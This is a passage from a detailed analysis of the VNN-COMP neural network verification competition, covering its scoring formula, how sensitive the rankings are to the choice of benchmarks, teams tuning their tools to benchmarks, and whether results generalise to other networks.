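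Kaulen's selection has this bias in both directions. The 18 timeouts favour α,β-CROWN's rivals, because α,β-CROWN solved none of them and a rival might solve a few. The other 42 instances favour α,β-CROWN, because it can settle every one within 1,000 seconds and a rival may not. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tools' strengths overlap. Many of the leading tools now use bound propagation with branching, so their failures probably overlap a good deal, which would make both effects smaller. A tool that uses a different approach could gain more on the timeouts and lose more on the other instances.

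The plain CROWN filter for CIFAR-100 is milder in one respect, because CROWN is only the first stage of α,β-CROWN, and the full tool can still solve many of the instances that plain CROWN cannot. The filter mainly disadvantages tools that stop at that stage. SuperSimple can prove one of the remaining instances only if its second version of CROWN, which optimises the bounds, succeeds where plain CROWN failed.

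A fairer filter would drop an instance only if several tools with different methods all found it easy, and would sort the rest by the tools' combined results. The obstacle is computing time, since the 2,994 timeouts alone took about 830 hours, or 35 days on one machine, and each additional tool would add more.

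## How far does the choice of benchmarks decide the ranking?

In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the choice of benchmarks decided several places in the ranking, but not first place. Dropping a single benchmark seldom changes much, but moving a group of benchmarks into or out of the main ranking can reorder the tools just behind the winner.

### The scoring formula

A tool earns 10 points for each instance it solves and loses 150 for each wrong answer. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" counts as zero. If a tool $t$ gives $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers on a benchmark $b$, its points there are

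$$P_{t,b} = 10c - 150w.$$

The organisers then divide by the points of the best tool on that benchmark and add up the results:

$$S_t = \sum_b 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\,P_{t,b})}{\max_s P_{s,b}}.$$

The written rules don't mention that negative benchmark scores are raised to zero, but the published results show it. Kaulen and colleagues list CORA with −40 points and a score of 0 on the cersyve benchmark in 2025, and CORA's benchmark scores add up to its total of 987.2 only if cersyve counts as 0. The 2023 and 2024 totals also fit a cut-off at zero.

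The scoring formula has changed in three ways since the first ranking. In 2021 only, as Brix and colleagues describe in their summary of the first three editions, a violation that a simple attack could find was worth 1 point instead of 10. The fastest tool on an instance also got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1, so a tool that solved everything slowly could score 83 out of 100 on a benchmark where a rival solved everything fastest. In 2023, the organisers dropped this speed bonus and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 to 150. The 2024 and 2025 reports repeat the sentence announcing the end of the bonus, which makes the change look more recent than it is.

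The 1-point rule would change scores on some benchmarks a lot today. On the CORA benchmark in 2025, nnenum proved 19 properties, almost as many as α,β-CROWN's 22, but it found only 4 violations to α,β-CROWN's 131 and scored 15. If a simple attack could find all 131 violations, nnenum would have scored 55 under the 2021 rule without the speed bonus.

### What one answer is worth

Because benchmarks have equal weight, an answer is worth more on a small benchmark than on a large one. These are the values for 2025:

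| Benchmark | Best tool's points | Value of one correct answer | Cost of one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 120 | 8.3 | 125 |
| cGAN | 210 | 4.8 | 71 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 320 | 3.1 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN | 600 | 1.7 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 1,860 | 0.5 | 8 |
| safeNLP | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

The last column ignores the cut-off, which prevents a tool from losing more than it has earned on the same benchmark.

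CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances, but its one wrong answer lowered its score on that benchmark from 91.7 to 0. Its one wrong answer on safeNLP lowered its score there by 1.4 points.

SafeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, has 1,080 of the 2,699 instances in the 2025 regular track. It would make up 40% of the result if all instances were pooled instead of weighting benchmarks equally. Equal weighting prevents this, but it also means that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight, as happened with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. In the 2024 extended track, the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf counted twice, once in its 2023 version and once in its 2024 version.

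The cut-off also weakens the penalty for wrong answers. A tool's score reaches zero when one in 16 of its answers is wrong, and further mistakes on that benchmark lose it no more points. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on SAT ReLU's logic puzzles, which brought it to −4,850 points. Without the cut-off, this benchmark would have taken 485 points off its total of 593.3. A program that always answered UNSAT would have scored 73 on LinearizeNN in 2025, on top of its full marks on NN4Sys. The cut-off would have kept its score from falling below zero on any other benchmark.

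A tool's score also depends on who else enters, because the best tool sets the divisor. Suppose tools A and B have these points on two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 166.7 |
| B | 800 | 600 | 180.0 |

B is ahead of A. If a third tool enters only the second benchmark and gets 1,200 points, A's score on that benchmark falls from 66.7 to 33.3 and B's from 100 to 50. A then leads B by 133.3 to 130, although the answers from A and B have not changed.

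Something similar happened in 2023, but it did not change the winner. Marabou's unsound proofs on the 200 vision-transformer (ViT) instances earned it a score of 100 and set the divisor for the other tools' scores, so α,β-CROWN scored only 39.5 for its 79 proofs.

### What coverage is worth

A tool that cannot run a benchmark scores 0 on it. If a tool already scores 90 on one benchmark, improving it there can add at most 10 points, while supporting a new benchmark can add up to 100.

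The 2025 results show how much the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. The third column counts the benchmarks on which a tool has a result, and the average covers only those.

| Tool | Total score | Benchmarks, of 16 | Average score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 97.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 89.4 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 81.9 | 2,092 |
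| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 70.5 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 53.1 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 67.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 65.9 | 1,439 |

NNV finished fifth with the lowest average and the fewest solved instances of all seven tools. It has a result on all 11 benchmarks that nnenum attempted. Of these, nnenum scored higher on eight, NNV on two, and they tied on one. Their totals on the 11 were 740 for nnenum and 596 for NNV. NNV made up the difference with about 200 points from four benchmarks where nnenum has no result.

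The final gap was 56.1 points, less than a tool can earn on one benchmark. One of the four benchmarks was the distribution-shift benchmark, whose networks contain sigmoids, while nnenum is built for ReLU networks. Solving 41 of its 72 instances, fewer than the 54 that NNV solved, would have put nnenum ahead.

Ranking tools by their average score on the benchmarks they attempt would not be better, because it would reward teams for entering only the benchmarks that suit their tools. FastBATLLNN, which handles one type of network, would have had a perfect average in 2023.

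In 2023, tools with results on more benchmarks ranked higher. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, the seven tools, from first to last, had results on 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 6 and 1 of the ten benchmarks. Coverage may not be the only cause of this order, since a team with time to support many kinds of network probably also has time to make its tool strong.

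The organisers know about this bias and defend it. Brix and colleagues call it a valuable incentive to develop methods that transfer easily to new problems. A practitioner with an unusual network benefits if several tools can at least load it. But the organisers also worry that the workload might put new teams off, and they advise newcomers to start with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which cover many of the benchmarks.

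The evidence for a deterrent effect is mixed. Teams dropped out between registration and submission in 2022, and the organisers suspected that the variety of benchmarks was part of the reason. In 2026, however, 13 tools took part, up from seven in 2025, although the main ranking had 24 benchmarks. Going by the affiliations that Ladner and colleagues list, three of the six tools that had not competed in 2025 came from organisations that already had a tool or an organiser in the competition that year, so newcomers account for only part of the increase.

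### Two rankings from the same answers

NNV's lead over nnenum in 2025 also depended on a rounding rule. The organisers' second count, which accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth, gave different totals:

| Tool | Official count | Second count | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | CIFAR-100, +32.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | SoundnessBench, −84.0 |
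| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | MetaRoom, −31.3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | SoundnessBench, −36.0 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | CIFAR-100, −100.0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | MetaRoom, +0.5 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | safeNLP, −64.4 |

NNV and nnenum swap places in the second count. On CIFAR-100, 19 of NNV's 190 proofs were rejected in that count, which left it with $171 \times 10 - 19 \times 150 = -1{,}140$ points and a score of 0. nnenum's results were the same in both counts, but it gained half a point because PyRAT, the best tool on MetaRoom in the official count, lost points on that benchmark, so nnenum's points there were divided by a smaller number.

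The swap involved only one benchmark, but because every benchmark had equal weight, those 19 answers were worth 100 points. The same 19 mistakes on safeNLP would have lowered the score by at most 28 points.

Under the 2026 rule, a borderline counterexample earns points but doesn't count against tools that answered UNSAT. This rule would probably have kept NNV in fifth place, but it doesn't establish which of the two tools was right.

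The 2021 ranking had a similar problem. Third place went to either ERAN or OVAL, depending on how the organisers measured start-up time and settled disagreements between tools.

### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

A simple way to test a ranking is to remove each benchmark in turn and add up the rest. Since a benchmark is worth at most 100 points, removing one cannot overturn a lead of more than 100. In the official 2025 count, only NNV and nnenum are less than 100 points apart.

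The published scores give these results:

| Edition | Places that never change | Places that change, and the benchmarks whose removal changes them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 2 to 4: traffic signs, VGGNet16 or ViT |
| 2024 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 4 and 5: ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN or safeNLP; 6 and 7: ACAS Xu or CORA |
| 2025, official count | 1 to 4, 7 | 5 and 6: CIFAR-100 or distribution shift |
| 2025, second count | 1 to 4, 7 | 5 and 6: MalBeWare or safeNLP |

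The order of NNV and nnenum in 2025 could therefore easily change under either count. In the second count, nnenum is ahead but would fall behind again without MalBeWare or safeNLP.

The 2023 ranking was the least stable. Only 8.6 points separated Marabou from PyRAT, and NeuralSAT was another 38.5 behind.

| Benchmark left out | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Marabou, 594.1 | PyRAT, 585.5 | NeuralSAT, 547.0 |
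| Traffic signs | PyRAT, 566.5 | Marabou, 548.9 | NeuralSAT, 547.0 |
| VGGNet16 | Marabou, 574.1 | NeuralSAT, 507.0 | PyRAT, 492.2 |
| ViT | PyRAT, 585.5 | NeuralSAT, 547.0 | Marabou, 494.1 |

The last row matters most because ViT is the benchmark on which Marabou's proofs were unsound. Without those 100 points, Marabou would have finished fourth. Its official second place therefore depended on an error that went undetected in the competition, as well as on the choice of benchmarks.

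Removing any single benchmark moves no tool by more than two places in any of the three years. Formatting errors had a much larger effect in 2024. NeuralSAT proved 489 properties in the regular track but finished last with a total of 0, because it reported its counterexamples in a slightly wrong format and the scoring program treated them as wrong answers. Brix and colleagues report a corrected score of 1,113.1, which would have put NeuralSAT second. CORA had the same problem, and the correction raised its score from 251.7 to 439.5.

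### Moving several benchmarks at once

Removing one benchmark is a mild test, since the teams' vote on the tracks moves whole groups. Four of the ten benchmarks scored in 2023 went into the extended track the following year: ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs and ml4acopf. If the 2023 ranking had used only the other six, the order behind α,β-CROWN would have been reversed:

| Tool | All ten benchmarks | Six later in the regular track |
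|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 591.4 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 428.8 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 473.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 507.0 |

The split into tracks affected second place in 2025 too. NeuralSAT beat PyRAT by 202 points in the regular track, but scored only about 127 points on the nine extended benchmarks, against PyRAT's 507. In a single ranking of all 25 benchmarks, PyRAT would have been second with about 1,736 points and NeuralSAT third with 1,557. The two tools would also swap places under the corrected 2024 scores, with PyRAT at 1,399 and NeuralSAT at 1,184.

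These combined rankings are partly hypothetical, because the NeuralSAT team listed only the regular benchmarks in 2025 and might have supported more of the others if they had counted toward the main result. NeuralSAT was stronger on the networks that most teams could handle, and PyRAT could handle more of the unusual ones, so "second best verifier" means different things on the two lists.

The choice of benchmarks matters less for first place. In the second count for 2025, α,β-CROWN had the top score or tied for it on all 16 regular benchmarks, as it did on all 12 in 2024, so no selection or weighting of those benchmarks could put another tool ahead of it. In the official 2025 count, it lost to NNV on CIFAR-100 and to PyRAT by one point on MetaRoom, but the runner-up, NeuralSAT, did not beat it on any regular benchmark. In 2023, leaving out any one benchmark would still have left it at least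 236 points ahead.

α,β-CROWN would still have won in 2025 without its own team's benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin. Four of the 16 regular benchmarks came from the team: NN4Sys, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench. Without them, α,β-CROWN would have scored 1,199 out of 1,200 and NeuralSAT 1,178, reducing the lead from 137 points to 21. The team's choice of benchmarks may have favored its tool. It may also be that the other 12 benchmarks are so easy that they barely separate the two best tools, and that the team supplied most of the hard ones. The scores fit both explanations, and both could be true.

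## Were the tools tuned to the benchmarks?

Many of the tools were tuned to the benchmarks, and the rules allowed it. Several teams say they chose their tool's methods separately for each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team says it does no tuning. The new random instances in the final run stop teams from memorising answers but do little to limit tuning, because the networks usually stay the same.

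### What the rules allowed

Brix and colleagues write in their summary of the first three editions that teams could tune their tools for each benchmark in 2021, using the initial set of instances. Teams could do the same in 2022, and in practice they also tuned for individual networks, using each network's statistics. Brix and colleagues don't name these statistics, but the numbers of inputs, layers and unstable neurons would all be useful.

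They also write that some tools were "heavily optimized for the specific benchmarks of that year's competition". This makes it hard to measure the field's progress by running tools on another year's benchmarks. If a 2022 tool does badly on a 2021 benchmark, its method may be worse, or it may just have the wrong settings, and we can't tell which from the score.

No later report announces a change. The rules for 2023, 2024 and 2025 cover time limits, hardware, scoring and file formats, but don't limit tuning. All three reports say that teams chose their parameters before the final test sets became public. The 2026 abstract says only that tool authors provided the parameters, which is the 2021 wording. This difference is probably editorial, because the list of changes for 2026 doesn't mention tuning.

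The NNV team has openly described its tuning since 2024, which is the best evidence that tuning remained allowed. Taylor Johnson, a member of that team, is also an organiser and has co-written every yearly report since 2021.

Tuning a tool to a benchmark is also technically easy, because the tool can often recognise the benchmark from its files. For example, a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs is almost certainly from ACAS Xu.

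### What there is to tune

Many of the most successful tools contain several verification methods, each with its own settings. Brix and colleagues note that performance can vary significantly with the choice of method and settings.

One choice is the *relaxation*, the simplified version of the network that a tool uses to compute bounds. A tighter relaxation takes longer on each subproblem but leaves fewer subproblems to solve. Suppose a loose one takes 1 millisecond per subproblem and a tight one takes 20. On a hard instance, the loose one might need 100,000 subproblems (100 seconds) and the tight one 2,000 (40 seconds). On an easy instance, the loose one might need 500 (half a second) and the tight one 50 (1 second).

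In 2021, the ERAN team used the same relaxations for every instance of a benchmark. The team acknowledges in the report by Bak and colleagues that ERAN could therefore fail to prove a property that a relaxation requiring more computation might have proved in time.

A tool can also hand part of the work to an integer-programming solver, which represents each ReLU exactly. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

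$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a),$$

where $a$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, the active case, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, the inactive one. The answers are precise, but the solver slows down sharply when many ReLUs are unstable. In 2021 the α,β-CROWN team used a solver only for networks on which it ran relatively fast. It computed the tightest possible bounds for as many neurons as the time limit allowed and left the others to the graphics processor.

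Numerical precision also trades off against speed. The ERAN team used 64-bit arithmetic, which was up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some graphics processors, and protecting against rounding errors took four times as many operations. Together, these could make a tool 64 times slower, so that it did only as much work in a five-minute limit as the faster arithmetic does in under five seconds.

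Finally, a team must decide how long to spend looking for counterexamples. An attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts evaluates the network about 100,000 times. That effort is wasted on NN4Sys, where every property was true in 2023 and 2025, but attacks earned all the points on the traffic sign benchmark in 2023.

### Why ACAS Xu and a residual network need different settings

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The smaller of the two residual networks in the 2021 competition takes a colour photograph as 3,072 inputs and has 6,244 ReLUs. Branch and bound can split either the inputs or the ReLUs, and the better choice differs between the two networks.

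On ACAS Xu, splitting inputs usually works well. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to five inputs with equally wide ranges, halving one input's range shrinks the neuron's range by 10%, and also narrows the range of every other neuron that uses that input. Cutting each input's range into eight pieces gives 32,768 boxes, small enough that most ReLUs are likely to be stable within each one. Splitting on ReLUs could be much worse, because even if only 30 of the network's 300 ReLUs needed a split, there could be $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion.

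In the residual network, a first-layer neuron might take input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 inputs. Halving the range of one input shrinks that neuron's range by less than 2% and doesn't affect first-layer neurons that take input from other parts of the picture. The property allows each pixel to change by only 2/255, so many ReLUs are probably stable already, and a tool can concentrate on the unstable ones that loosen the final bound most.

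The best batch size (the number of subproblems the graphics processor handles at once) also differs. One common way to bound a layer needs a coefficient for every pairing of a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another. For two ACAS Xu layers of 50 neurons, that is 2,500 coefficients, or 10 kilobytes at four bytes each. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold more than two million such sets. Two layers of 2,000 neurons need 16 megabytes, so only 1,500 sets would fit. A tool that kept a batch size suited to ACAS Xu would therefore run out of memory on the larger network, and reducing the batch size to suit that network would leave most of the card idle on ACAS Xu.

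A program could make both choices itself by counting inputs and neurons. The OVAL and PyRAT teams both describe splitting inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. A general rule like this helps anyone who uses the tool, but a setting chosen only by testing on the ACAS Xu benchmark is no use for a new network unless the developer explains how to choose it.

### What the teams say

Teams write their own entries for the yearly reports, and the entries often leave unclear whether a person or the program picks the settings.

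| Tool | Years | The team's account |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 2021 | Same relaxations for every instance of a benchmark |
| MN-BaB | 2022 | Modes selected by hand for each benchmark or network type |
| Marabou | 2022–2024 | A uniform strategy |
| NNV | 2023 | No fine-tuning for individual benchmarks |
| NNV | 2024–2026 | Approach tailored to the benchmark |
| PyRAT | 2023–2025 | Modes selected depending on the benchmark |
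| NeuralSAT | 2024–2026 | No tuning needed |
| Agate | 2026 | Smaller batches for benchmarks with large networks, no other tuning |

The MN-BaB team is the most explicit about its tuning. Its entry in the report by Müller and colleagues describes three methods: the standard one of splitting on neurons, splitting on inputs, and giving the whole problem to an integer-programming solver. The team chose among them manually, and used 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic depending on the benchmark. MN-BaB finished second that year.

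In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, the NNV team says that it used the same approach for all properties. NNV solved 155 instances in 2023 and came sixth of seven. For 2024, the team told Brix and colleagues that it tailored the approach to each benchmark. NNV normally samples some inputs, then tries a coarse approximation, a finer one and finally an exact analysis. The team could now start the analysis at any of these levels, depending on the size of the network and its inputs. NNV solved 736 instances in 2024 and came fifth of eight.

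That is a big improvement, but tuning may explain only part of it. The tool and the list of benchmarks also changed, and in 2023 the organisers marked 35 of NNV's answers wrong. Of these, 27 were on the Collins Aerospace maintenance benchmark, which had exactly 27 violated properties. This looks more like a fault in how NNV reported counterexamples than a poor choice of settings.

The most important case on the other side is NeuralSAT, whose team says that, unlike many other tools, it runs on the competition's wide range of benchmarks without parameter tuning. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, so if that is accurate, a tool can do very well without separate settings for each benchmark. However, its developers still had to choose default settings. If they tested those on competition benchmarks, the tool would still be tuned to the competition as a whole, though ordinary users would at least get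 the same settings.

"Uniform" is also open to interpretation in Marabou's case. The team reports a uniform strategy, but a note about the vision transformers describes how the competition version computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi "for this benchmark". Marabou may do this for every network with similar operations, in which case both statements are true.

After SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on SAT ReLU in 2025, its developer added a mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, according to Ladner and colleagues. This mode never answers UNSAT, because a random search through true-or-false assignments cannot prove that none of them works. In the 2026 regular track, SobolBox gave only two wrong answers, both on cGAN. The new mode was clearly useful for SAT ReLU, but it is also a sensible way to treat any network with binary inputs and outputs, so it is debatable whether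 the change was tuning or just a correction.

### Licences and competition versions

The α,β-CROWN team's entries don't list the settings for each benchmark, but they do mention which benchmarks require a commercial solver.

| Year | Benchmarks that need a solver |
|---|---|
| 2021 | mnistfc, eran, marabou-cifar10 and verivital (Gurobi) |
| 2022 | MNIST FC (Gurobi), Oval21 (CPLEX) |
| 2023 | Traffic signs (Gurobi) |
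| 2024–2026 | "Certain benchmarks" (Gurobi) |

In 2021 the tool therefore used a solver on four of its nine benchmarks, but not on ACAS Xu or the residual networks. Size alone doesn't explain the choice, because the tool used the solver on marabou-cifar10, whose largest network has 10,528 ReLUs, but not on the smaller residual network, which has 6,244.

The team needed CPLEX for oval21 in 2022 but not in 2021. The benchmark contained the same networks in both years, so the method must have changed. The team probably used CPLEX to generate *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that hold for every real behaviour of the network but rule out some of the impossible behaviours that a relaxation allows. In 2024 the team added a way to derive cutting planes without an outside solver.

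These lists show that α,β-CROWN worked differently on different benchmarks. The program could have made these choices by following a rule about network size and structure, so a person may not have made each one.

Since 2022, the team has also published a separate competition version each year, with a note that it is only for reproducing the competition results and that users should install the main version for anything else. The ERAN and MN-BaB teams gave similar advice. The practice has a harmless purpose, since a frozen copy lets others repeat the results while development continues. But anyone who follows the advice is not running exactly the program that competed, and may get different settings.

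Comparing the settings requires the exact version that ran, but the version identifiers in the reports are not always reliable. NeuralSAT has the same identifier in 2023 and 2024, although its team describes major improvements between those years. CORA has the same identifier in 2024 and 2025, although the links lead to different repositories. Teams evidently copy text from one year's entry to the next. NeuralSAT's statement about tuning has hardly changed since 2024, so its repetition in the 2025 and 2026 reports adds little evidence for the original claim.

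### Do new random instances limit tuning?

Suppose a benchmark has 200 practice instances and the organisers later draw 200 new ones. A team that stored the practice answers would gain nothing in the final run. But a team could also compare two settings and find that one solves 60% of the practice instances and the other 75%. Chance typically moves each figure by about three percentage points, so the difference is very probably real and should carry over to the new instances, which use the same network, dataset and $\epsilon$.

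Random instances thus guard against memorising answers and against choosing a setting because of a few lucky successes. Teams can still tune a tool to a network and learn what kind of answers to expect. For example, a team that has found only true properties on NN4Sys can reduce its search for counterexamples there, whichever instances come next.

The published results confirm that at least one benchmark really does get new instances. When tools settle every instance of a benchmark, the numbers of true and false properties depend only on the instances:

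| Benchmark | 2023, true / false | 2025, true / false | 2026, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 35 / 27 | 39 / 23 | 45 / 17 |

The Collins Aerospace set has 62 instances each year, but the mix of true and false properties changes, so the instances must have changed too. TLLVerifyBench draws on a fixed pool of networks and had 15 true and 17 false properties in both 2023 and 2025.

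ACAS Xu has no such protection. A program that recognised the files could get full marks without verifying anything. It could answer UNSAT from a stored list for 139 instances and supply stored counterexamples, which would pass every check, for the other 47.

Nothing in the results suggests that any team tuned its tool to the benchmarks. In 2023, only nnenum solved all 186 instances of one benchmark. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, lost 150 points on it for one wrong answer and came fifth of six tools. In 2026, three of the 13 tools solved the full set.

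A team could, less blatantly, adjust its settings until its tool solved the last few instances. This would now add very little to a stronger tool's score. In 2026 CORA solved 184 ACAS Xu instances and NeuralSAT 183, for scores of 98.9 and 98.4. Perfect results would have added less than two points to either tool's total, out of a possible 2,400.

### Settings that suit the contest but not the user

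Some settings make sense only under the competition's scoring. An unsolved instance scores zero whether a tool stops after one second or runs until the time limit, so the best strategy is always to keep running. Brix and colleagues point out that users with many properties to check may prefer a tool that detects early when it can't solve an instance.

A tool might face 100 properties with a limit of 100 seconds each. It solves 60 of them within 10 seconds and five more just before the limit, and never solves the other 35. If it works on each property until it solves it or reaches the limit, it takes up to 4,600 seconds and solves 65. If it gives up on each property after 10 seconds, it takes at most 1,000 seconds and solves 60. Many users would prefer the second strategy, even though a competitor should choose the first.

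Brix and colleagues suggested giving each tool a batch of properties with a shared time limit. Tools would then benefit from stopping early and could reuse work between properties of the same network. This suggestion also remains on the list of ideas for future editions.

### Should the competition restrict tuning?

The main argument for allowing tuning is that it shows each tool at its best. If two tools run with poor settings, a comparison may reflect the settings more than the methods. Tuning is also realistic for some users. An aircraft manufacturer that needs to verify one network can spend months on it and ask the tool's developers for help.

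Every team may tune its tool to the benchmarks, and the organisers have made this easier. From 2022, teams could run as many tests as they needed for free on the same types of machine as in the final evaluation, which a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for at first. By 2026 the cost of running so many tools had become a concern, and the organisers published their evaluation platform so that teams could test on their own servers, though they acknowledge that this assumes a team has one.

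Every team may tune its tool, but some teams have more people to do it. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues lists eight members for the α,β-CROWN team and one for the SobolBox team. Trying out settings on 16 benchmarks is a lot of work for one person. But NeuralSAT came second with a team of two, so a small team can compete if its tool needs little tuning.

The argument against tuning is that it makes scores depend on expertise that most users lack. Brix and colleagues write that choosing the right settings for a new problem is essential for practitioners but highly challenging, because many parameters interact in complex ways. A high score shows what a tool can do when its developers have studied the networks in advance, and someone with a new network may get a much worse result.

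Konstantin Kaulen says he entered SuperSimple partly because the leading verifiers are hard to configure, and he wanted an indication of what non-experts could achieve with a simple tool. The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN doesn't measure the effect of tuning, though, because SuperSimple also has no branch and bound. A better comparison would run the same version of α,β-CROWN twice, once with its default settings and once with its competition settings.

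In their three-year summary, Brix and colleagues proposed restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks to encourage tools that configure themselves. They suggested generating random networks as well as random properties. They also raised the idea of a separate category for programs that choose among existing methods.

How well random networks would work depends on how they vary. If a proposer retrains the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, much the same tool settings will probably suit the new network. Changing the number of layers, the width or the training method would be a harder test. Image classifier benchmarks would require training many networks, but some other benchmarks could produce varied networks with little computation. SAT ReLU, for example, already builds a separate network from each logic formula.

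A ban on separate settings for each benchmark would be hard to enforce. A developer could replace "on ACAS Xu, split inputs" with "if the network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, split inputs", and the organisers would have to decide whether that was tuning or a legitimate automatic rule. Keeping some networks secret until teams have submitted their tools would avoid that decision, but a tool might fail on a secret network because of an unsupported layer rather than its settings. The organisers could reduce that risk by announcing the permitted layer types in advance.

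The competition has not adopted any such restriction. The reports for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 all list "the reduction of tool tuning" among ideas for future competitions, in nearly identical sentences. Participants have a say in the rules, and teams that have invested in tuning have little reason to ask for a limit.

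## Do results on the benchmarks carry over to other networks?

The competition has never directly tested whether its results carry over to other networks. Its results show that tools improve on the same networks from year to year, and experiments outside the competition show that better settings can let tools solve many instances that would otherwise time out. Neither finding lets someone with a new network predict how well a high-ranking tool will do on it.

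### What overfitting would look like

Tuning a tool to a benchmark isn't the same as overfitting to it. The tuned settings may work just as well on other networks of the same kind, and then the benchmark score is a fair guide. A tool is overfitted to the extent that its gain from tuning disappears on networks that its developers did not prepare for. Measuring this takes four runs of one version of the tool. Here are made-up shares of instances solved:

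| Settings | Competition networks | Comparable new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 60% | 58% |
| Tuned on the competition networks | 80% | 63% |

In this example, tuning gains 20 percentage points on the competition networks but only 5 on the new ones, so 15 of the 20 points are specific to the benchmarks. If the last figure were 77%, nearly all of the gain would carry over.

Default settings can also come from years of testing on the benchmarks, in which case the scores in both rows would fall from left to right. But they could equally fall because the new networks are harder. A simple tool with little to tune, such as SuperSimple, the minimal tool that solved 46% of the regular track in 2026, could help distinguish these explanations. If SuperSimple also solved about 46% of the new instances while another tool dropped from 90% to 60%, greater difficulty would be a less likely explanation.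 It would still be possible, because SuperSimple's score only measures how many instances are easy.

For most tools the competition fills in only the bottom-left cell.

### The same benchmarks in different years

The organisers kept one benchmark from the first edition, cifar2020, as an unscored point of comparison in 2021 and 2022. It probably includes the two COLT-trained networks from 2020, on which VeriNet had left 38 of 138 images undecided. After the 2022 edition, Brix and colleagues reported, without giving an exact number, that only a few cifar2020 instances remained unsolved, so the benchmark could show very little further improvement.

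That is fast progress, and overfitting is less likely to explain it than on a scored benchmark. The images were the same every year, so teams could have tuned their tools to them, but they had little reason to because they earned no points for the set.

Hardware is a bigger complication. In 2020 the teams used their own machines, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, and none used a graphics processor. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of roughly equal cost, and teams could choose one with a graphics processor. In 2022 they added a machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. The top three teams that year all chose machines with graphics processors, and so did the top eight in 2026. Many newer methods are designed for graphics processors, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better methods alone.

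ACAS Xu has the longest record of progress on identical problems. Reluplex needed 50 hours for property 6 in 2017. Only one tool settled the full set of 186 instances in 2023. Three did in 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, which makes them at least 1,500 times faster than Reluplex on property 6, though on newer machines. Verifiers have become much better at ACAS Xu, but these results can't show how much of that improvement applies to other small controllers, because developers have had the same networks and properties since 2017.

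The vision transformer benchmark, ViT, is more informative because its proposers draw the images at random. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of 200 instances in 2023 and 125 of 200 in 2025. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10, so the improvement is almost certainly real. It could come from better methods, settings that suit these two networks, or a change of machine or time limit. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, and by 2025 the team had spent two more years with access to the same networks.

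Someone could distinguish between these explanations by training ten more transformers of the same design and running the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN on them. The training would take little computation because the transformers have only about 70,000 parameters. If α,β-CROWN proved about as many properties on the new networks as on the originals, its settings would not be specific to the two networks in the benchmark.

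Brix and colleagues considered scoring every old benchmark again each year but judged this too much work for participants. They suggested carrying forward one particularly challenging and representative benchmark from each edition. In their 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues still describe scored benchmarks for tracking progress between years only as an idea for the future.

### What better settings are worth

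König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how settings affect two older verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Both competed in 2020, and Venus competed again in 2021. Each turns a verification problem into an integer program and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. The verifiers' developers had left Gurobi's settings mostly at their defaults, and König searched for better values for 62 of these settings.

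For each of two MNIST networks, the search used 184 instances, half for trying out settings and half for checking them. A program called SMAC tried settings and built a statistical model of which ones ran fast, which it used to choose what to try next. A second program, Hydra, repeated this process up to four times, each time counting a new group of settings' results only on instances where it beat the groups already chosen. The search took 192 hours, plus time for checking. The result was a *portfolio* of up to four copies of the solver with different settings, which run side by side until one finds an answer. König gave the portfolio and the default solver the same total processor time.

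| Verifier | Network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Reduction in penalised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | SDPdMLPA (MNIST) | 17.66% | 14.96% | 2.4-fold |
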